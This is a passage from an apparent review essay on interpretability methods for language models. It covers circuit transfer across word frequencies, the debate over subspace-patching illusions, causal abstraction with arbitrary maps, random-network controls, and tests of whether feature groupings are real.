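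A strict intersection can be a poor way to merge circuits, as the last column shows. In the largest model, the intersection kept only 14% of a full circuit's accuracy, whereas the connections found for at least three of the five sets recovered nearly all of it. One explanation is that the model has several routes for the same information. If any two of three routes are enough, different searches may drop different routes. The intersection could then lose all three, while a majority vote would keep the routes that most searches retained.

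A second test is harder to interpret. The researchers started with the intersection and added what they describe as the connections found for only one set. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that set and by 0.733 on the others, so 97% of the benefit carried over. But the gain on that set equals the whole gap between the intersection and the full circuit, and elsewhere the paper reports that connections found for only one set contribute almost nothing. The added connections therefore probably included many that several sets share, which would explain why they helped on all of them.

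The circuits were also not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two ranges of rarer words scored 92% on the two ranges of more common words, but circuits from the common ranges scored 72% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rare words are larger and contain most of the connections in the others. A general circuit for copying should therefore be based partly on rare words.

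They also swapped the model's internal state at the final position between prompts from different frequency ranges. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same range. But these results come from the layer where swaps worked best, which was usually near the end of the network. By then the state may already contain the answer, so the test is weak evidence that the model reached it by the same steps in each range.

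The control experiment on small transformers trained to follow two rules is the best reason to trust the transfer results. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the rules used different components. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and their accuracy on the other rule was 58%, where guessing between the two rules' answers would give 50%. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct, though it might miss a subtler separation in an ordinary language model.

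A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results. Circuits for nouns of different frequencies overlapped roughly as much as repeated circuits for the same frequency. Connections found for at least three of five sets recovered 99.6% to 103.8% of the circuits' accuracy on average, depending on the model.

### The level of detail changes the answer

Testing whole components instead of single connections raised accuracy most for the intersection of the five copying circuits in the largest Pythia model, from about 12% to about 97%. The intersection therefore includes nearly all the components of a general copying circuit but only a fraction of the connections. Franco and colleagues also found that circuits look more alike when described by their components than by their signals. A researcher is therefore more likely to find one general circuit by comparing lists of heads than by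 comparing the signals between them.

The two studies are compatible because they varied different things. Reversing the names changes which cues identify the answer, whereas replacing common words with rare ones leaves the copying rule unchanged. Each copying circuit was also derived from 1,050 prompts without distinguishing token positions, so it may already combine several prompt-level circuits like those Franco and colleagues found. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked how the importance of shared connections was distributed across positions. This distribution differed slightly but consistently more between frequency ranges than between repeated samples from the same range, a difference their main method can't detect.

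A transfer test on IOI would help settle whether GPT-2's two clusters can be merged. Researchers could keep only the connections and signals traced for one name order and measure accuracy on the other. If accuracy stayed high, the clusters would be interchangeable, and a majority vote could combine them. If it fell towards chance, a general circuit would need a branch for each name order and a rule for when each applies, like the combined causal models that assign different addition problems to different simple algorithms.

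## Do the groups belong to the model or to the researcher's account of it?

Repeated searches of the largest Pythia model found circuits that copied text about equally well but had quite different connections. The evidence didn't determine which of these circuits to publish, and the same may be true of groupings. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some think a group is real if treating it as a unit correctly predicts the results of new interventions. Others think many incompatible groupings would pass the same tests, so the published one partly reflects what the researcher expected.

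### The case for each position

Geiger and colleagues defend a version of the first view. They hold that explaining an outcome means knowing what would change it and what would have happened under other conditions. If a high-level description gets all of this right, people can use it to control the network reliably in terms they understand, and it's hard to see what could still be wrong with it.

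They also use three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something. A "Texas" group would meet them if its activity shows whether the state is Texas, the model uses that information to answer, and the activity can misrepresent the state. For example, if a prompt about Oakland activated the Texas group and led the model to answer "Austin", the group would explain the error.

The second view starts from redundancy. A large network often has several pathways that are each enough to produce the same behaviour, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls overdetermination. Interventions on two different pathways can then both succeed, even though a researcher would describe the pathways in different terms. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, point to a similar case in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions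 of classical mechanics use different quantities but make identical predictions.

People who hold the second view can accept that a "Texas" group controls the output, but they deny that this is evidence for that grouping over other groupings.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues tested whether only one explanation meets the usual criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to check possible explanations by brute force.

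They first found 85 circuits that still had perfect accuracy with everything outside them deleted. They then labelled each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, in every way that fitted its activations. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent labellings on average, for a total of about 45,500.

One neuron can have two labels. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so its activation is 0 if neither is true, 1 if one is true and 2 if both are. It computes OR if a researcher counts any activation above 0.5 as "true", and AND if they count only activations above 1.5. The labels for later neurons have to fit this choice, which rules out some combinations but often leaves many.

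Next, the researchers started from two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and searched for sets of neurons that could hold the intermediate values. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly under interchange interventions, and there were 159 different ways to place them in the network.

The totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because many of these explanations may differ only by a connection or two. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in a different part of the network as a separate explanation. But two different algorithms with perfect scores are a problem for anyone who treats a perfect score as proof that an explanation is correct.

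As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though going beyond about four gates didn't reduce it further. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which have to do many things with the same parts. But in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers, which are small, contained 3,209 valid circuits on their own. Any of these can be joined to the complete earlier layers, so the whole network has at least that many.

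### What if the translation can be anything?

Méloux and colleagues matched variables to sets of whole neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) also allows rotations of a layer's state, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require researchers to stop there. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map between the network and the algorithm can be any reversible function. They make five assumptions:

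1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as pieces of text can.
2. Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
3. In every layer, there is at least one state that leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, they prove that every algorithm for the task is a valid abstraction of every such network. By the second assumption, each state identifies its input, so a sufficiently complicated map can recognise the input and work out the value of any proposed variable. After a swap, the map can run the algorithm itself and choose a state from which the network only has to output the resulting answer. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists.

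The theorem shows that such maps exist, but not that anyone could find them. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The proposed variable recorded which of the two names in an indirect object identification (IOI) sentence was repeated. With a flexible nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) reached 100% even in models with random weights. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the model can do the task, because models with random weights can't.

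The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but the most complex map was nearly perfect at every stage of training. A linear map came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's.

Flexible maps can also make it harder to tell where a variable is. In a small network that compares two pairs of objects, linear maps found the variables for whether each pair matched much less reliably in the third layer than in earlier ones, but a nonlinear map found them almost perfectly in all three layers.

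But the flexible maps did not always succeed. One algorithm for the comparison task stores the first object, and every map scored about 50% on it, no better than guessing. The IOI maps had low IIA on names that had not appeared in training, apparently because they had learned facts about particular names rather than a general way to read the variable.

### The dispute over subspace patching

Restricting the maps to straight directions doesn't remove every difficulty. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that patching along a single direction can create a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Their toy network takes a number *x*, computes three hidden values and combines them:

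hidden values = (*x*, 0, *x*)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = *x*

The first value is disconnected, because the output is not computed from it. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries *x* to the output.

Now suppose *x* is 1 and a researcher patches in values from a run where *x* is 5. Patching the third value changes the output to 5, as expected. Patching along the diagonal direction between the first and second values also changes the output to 5. The first value differs between the two runs, and this patch transfers part of that difference to the second value, which had been dormant. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the diagonal direction carries *x*.

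Makelov and colleagues reported the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for a direction that carries the position of the repeated name in IOI sentences. They searched the layer 8 MLP, which the original IOI study had not found important, and the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much of the logit difference between the right and wrong names each patch removed. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average, which is the intended result.

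| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model give the right answer, while patching one direction within it removed nearly half the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers dropped the part of the direction that can't influence the output. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same test, so they regard it as genuine.

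In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" and described the results as ordinary facts about how networks spread information across neurons. They also argued that the MLP direction was a failed search rather than a misleading success, because it changed only about 4% of predictions. The logit measure can make a small effect look large. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half the logit difference but leaves the prediction the same. Makelov and colleagues had already defended the measure, arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so a single component can matter without changing the answer by itself.

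Wu and colleagues were more persuasive about a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction found this way may just copy one answer into one prompt, so it needs to be tested on facts that were not used to find it.

Their other main objection was that the test for illusions would reject the third value in the toy network, which everyone agrees is genuine. They removed the disconnected part of that direction and calculated that a patch from 5 into 1 would then give only 1.8. But patching along a direction requires rescaling what remains to length 1, which their calculation doesn't do. With the rescaling, the output is 5 and the genuine direction passes. The diagonal direction also passes, because the toy network's output is a single number and every direction that affects it leaves the same remainder. The example therefore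 can't show whether the test works in GPT-2, where the connected part has up to 768 dimensions.

Makelov and colleagues also concede that calling one direction in the toy network "real" is artificial, because rotating the coordinates makes the diagonal direction take the role of the third value. They argue that a similar change of coordinates in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream. Whether the MLP direction is an illusion therefore depends partly on whether a researcher treats the boundary between those components as natural.

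Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* why a part can have a larger effect than the whole. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of a state's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole state. By this rule, if the whole MLP contributes −8% and one direction contributes 46.7%, the rest of the MLP contributes about −55%. The direction's effect looks large because the patch leaves out the parts that normally counteract it.

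DAS often favours such directions because its usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. In one small model, a learned direction in the final state had three times the effect of replacing the entire input. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, making the target the input's effect instead of the largest possible one. Across fourteen models, this brought the effect in the final state close to that of the input.

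The same comparison would be useful for supernodes, because researchers often amplify the features in a supernode far beyond normal levels. If swapping a group changes the output more than swapping the model's whole state in the same places, some of the effect comes from how the researcher chose or scaled the group.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Another way to check a method is to run it on a network that can't contain what the method is looking for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found areas that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

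The paper reports a similar experiment on a BERT model with random weights. Some of the model's activity correlated with whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, and a simple classifier could partly predict this from the model's states. The correlations were individually weak, and a standard correction for multiple comparisons should remove them, but the classifier's success is harder to dismiss. A random network probably still passes on information about which words are present, so a classifier can learn to predict sentiment from its states even though the network was never trained.

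*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also cites Heap and colleagues (2025), who found apparently interpretable features when they trained sparse autoencoders on random transformers. Features from random and trained models can therefore get similar interpretability scores. This is a particular concern when researchers judge groups by their descriptions. Features from a random transformer could respond to related words and form groups with clear themes, even though the model never learned to use them.

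Researchers can control for this by running the same software on copies of the model with random weights and comparing the scores. If the real model were no different from 20 random copies, it would have a 1 in 21 chance, or just under 5%, of scoring higher than all of them. Less drastic controls scramble only one part of the model, or rotate its states at random, to test more specific explanations of a high score.

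Some studies of grouping have used controls like these. Filan and colleagues compared trained networks with shuffled copies, and the original work on DAS used untrained networks as a control. But no published study seems to have built supernodes from a random transformer and scored them alongside supernodes from a trained one.

### Can stricter rules narrow the choice?

Limiting researchers to linear maps is the simplest reply to Sutter and colleagues' theorem. It has some support, because linear maps fitted better as Pythia learned the task, whereas the most flexible maps fitted before it had learned anything. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this into a formal reason for preferring linear maps. Linear maps also sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, so the maps may have learned part of the task. The restriction also wouldn't help with the tiny XOR networks,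 where thousands of explanations fitted without any rotation.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and agree that, if any map is allowed, a network implements every algorithm for its task in a minimal sense. But they add that most of these descriptions explain very little.

One of their examples is a circuit that checks whether two pairs of objects are both matched or both mismatched. One part checks the first pair, and another computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No part checks the second pair, but a researcher can recover that information by comparing the two parts' values, which are the same exactly when the second pair matches. A suitable map therefore gives the circuit a variable for the second pair. To intervene on these variables, the researcher sometimes has to replace the rules the parts use to compute their values, not just the values.

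Geiger and colleagues distinguish useful descriptions from contrived ones by whether they predict behaviour on new kinds of input. Suppose a model seems to check whether a price lies between two limits, and a researcher found the variable for this using prices in dollars. If the variable is part of a general procedure, it should also work for prices in Turkish lira. They cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar versions of a task. The failure on unseen names shows that this test can also reveal that a map is bad.

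For a supernode, the equivalent would be to fix the "state" group using some cities and test it on others, including cities whose features the researcher had not seen. This test is demanding, but it may not identify a single best grouping, because two groupings could make the same predictions on every new input that researchers try.

Scientists often choose the simplest of the explanations that predict equally well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, point out that simplicity can mean fewer entities, a shorter description, or a shorter program that generates the explanation, and that these measures can rank explanations differently. A diagram with five large groups has fewer boxes than one with eight, but it may need a longer description if the large groups have many exceptions. In Méloux and colleagues' networks, more than one explanation remained even after choosing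 for simplicity.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be hard to vary, which they define with a score:

score = log(accuracy) − complexity

An explanation is hard to vary if every small change lowers its score. Researchers can test groups for this by moving a feature from one group to another. If no prediction gets worse, the boundary between those groups is arbitrary, at least for that feature. The shuffling test on the hand-made Dallas groups was a crude version of this test, since it moved many features at once and made every swap fail. Moving them one at a time would show which boundaries matter.

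Another approach is to compare explanations across networks. Sun and Toneva, whose measure separated sorting programs from counting programs, also applied it to GPT-2 and Pythia language models that do the IOI task. They made variants of each model by altering components outside its published circuit. The score is high when two models seem to share an algorithm. It averaged 0.73 within one model family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier research that traced different circuits in the two families.

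This is good evidence that models can differ in ways that don't depend on anyone's labels. But Sun and Toneva used existing circuits to decide which components they could alter. If several circuits fit equally well, the choice of circuit could affect the score. Their method also compares whole states, so researchers can't use it to find the boundaries between groups.

### When the units are already fragments

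All these replies assume that the parts being grouped are reasonable ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) would suggest that the lookup features for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku may instead be fragments of a helix, a curve that circles repeatedly while moving steadily in one direction.

The circular part can compute the last digit of the sum. If the ten digits are placed around a circle, 36° apart, 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. Adding the angles gives 540°, which is a full turn plus 180°, the position of 5, the last digit of 6 + 9. The same rule works for every pair of digits, whereas a lookup account would need up to 55 features, one for each pair if order doesn't matter.

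Training can push a transcoder to break up such a circle. Its features can't be negative, so it needs four of them to cover the left, right, up and down directions, and two of these would be active for eight of the ten digits. If it learns ten narrow features instead, one per digit, only one is active at a time. Training penalises active features, so it favours the second solution, even though that solution uses more features and hides the circle.

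Grouping the fragments can repair some of this damage, but an ordinary supernode diagram doesn't show how they are arranged. For example, it can't show that the group for 6 lies between those for 5 and 7. A two-dimensional linear map could still find the circle, and Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that language models have features that need more than one dimension. The problem therefore comes from treating each feature as a single direction, not from linear maps in general.

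The swap that changed a predicted year from 1995 to 1998 fits both accounts, because the same change can be described as a turn of three steps on the circle. A sharper test would be to rotate the model's state by one step (36°) and check whether the last digit of the answer rises by one on every sum. If it did, a single operation would have the same effect as many separate features, and the lookup groups would seem more likely to be a product of the transcoder.

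### Tests that could separate the two positions

Matched random groups are the most common control so far, and they almost never produced the intended answer in Birardi and Paulo's swaps between capitals. But they are a weak test of whether many groupings would work, because people who hold that view expect sensible alternatives to succeed, not random ones. A better comparison would use groups with the same number of features and the same total influence, made by a different method or by a researcher with a different hypothesis.

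Researchers could limit how far their expectations shape the result by fixing their predictions in advance. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues partly did this, choosing their groups in advance but not the layers for each intervention. To do it fully, researchers would publish the groups, the interventions, their strengths and the expected answers before anyone ran the model, which no supernode study seems to have done.

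It is also unclear whether two people would draw the same groups. To test this, they could label the same graph separately and measure their agreement with the adjusted Rand index. In a similar exercise in neuroscience, different teams analysed the same brain scans and reached different conclusions. Patel and colleagues compared human groups with automatic ones, but they measured how coherent each set was, not whether two people agreed. Low agreement would mean that a published diagram depends heavily on who drew it. High agreement would be less informative, because people with similar training may share the same expectations even if the groups are not in the model.

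Researchers could test whether groups are stable across dictionaries, which doesn't depend on what people expect. They could train several transcoders on one model, with different random seeds and sizes, and group each one's features by the same rule. The features wouldn't match one to one, so the comparison would have to use what the groups do, such as whether swapping each transcoder's "state" group changes the same answers. Researchers have compared individual features across dictionaries and found that they vary with the seed and dictionary size, but they don't appear to have done the same for groups. If the features changed from one transcoder to the next but the groups' effects stayed the same, there would be stronger evidence that the groups are in the model than that their features are.
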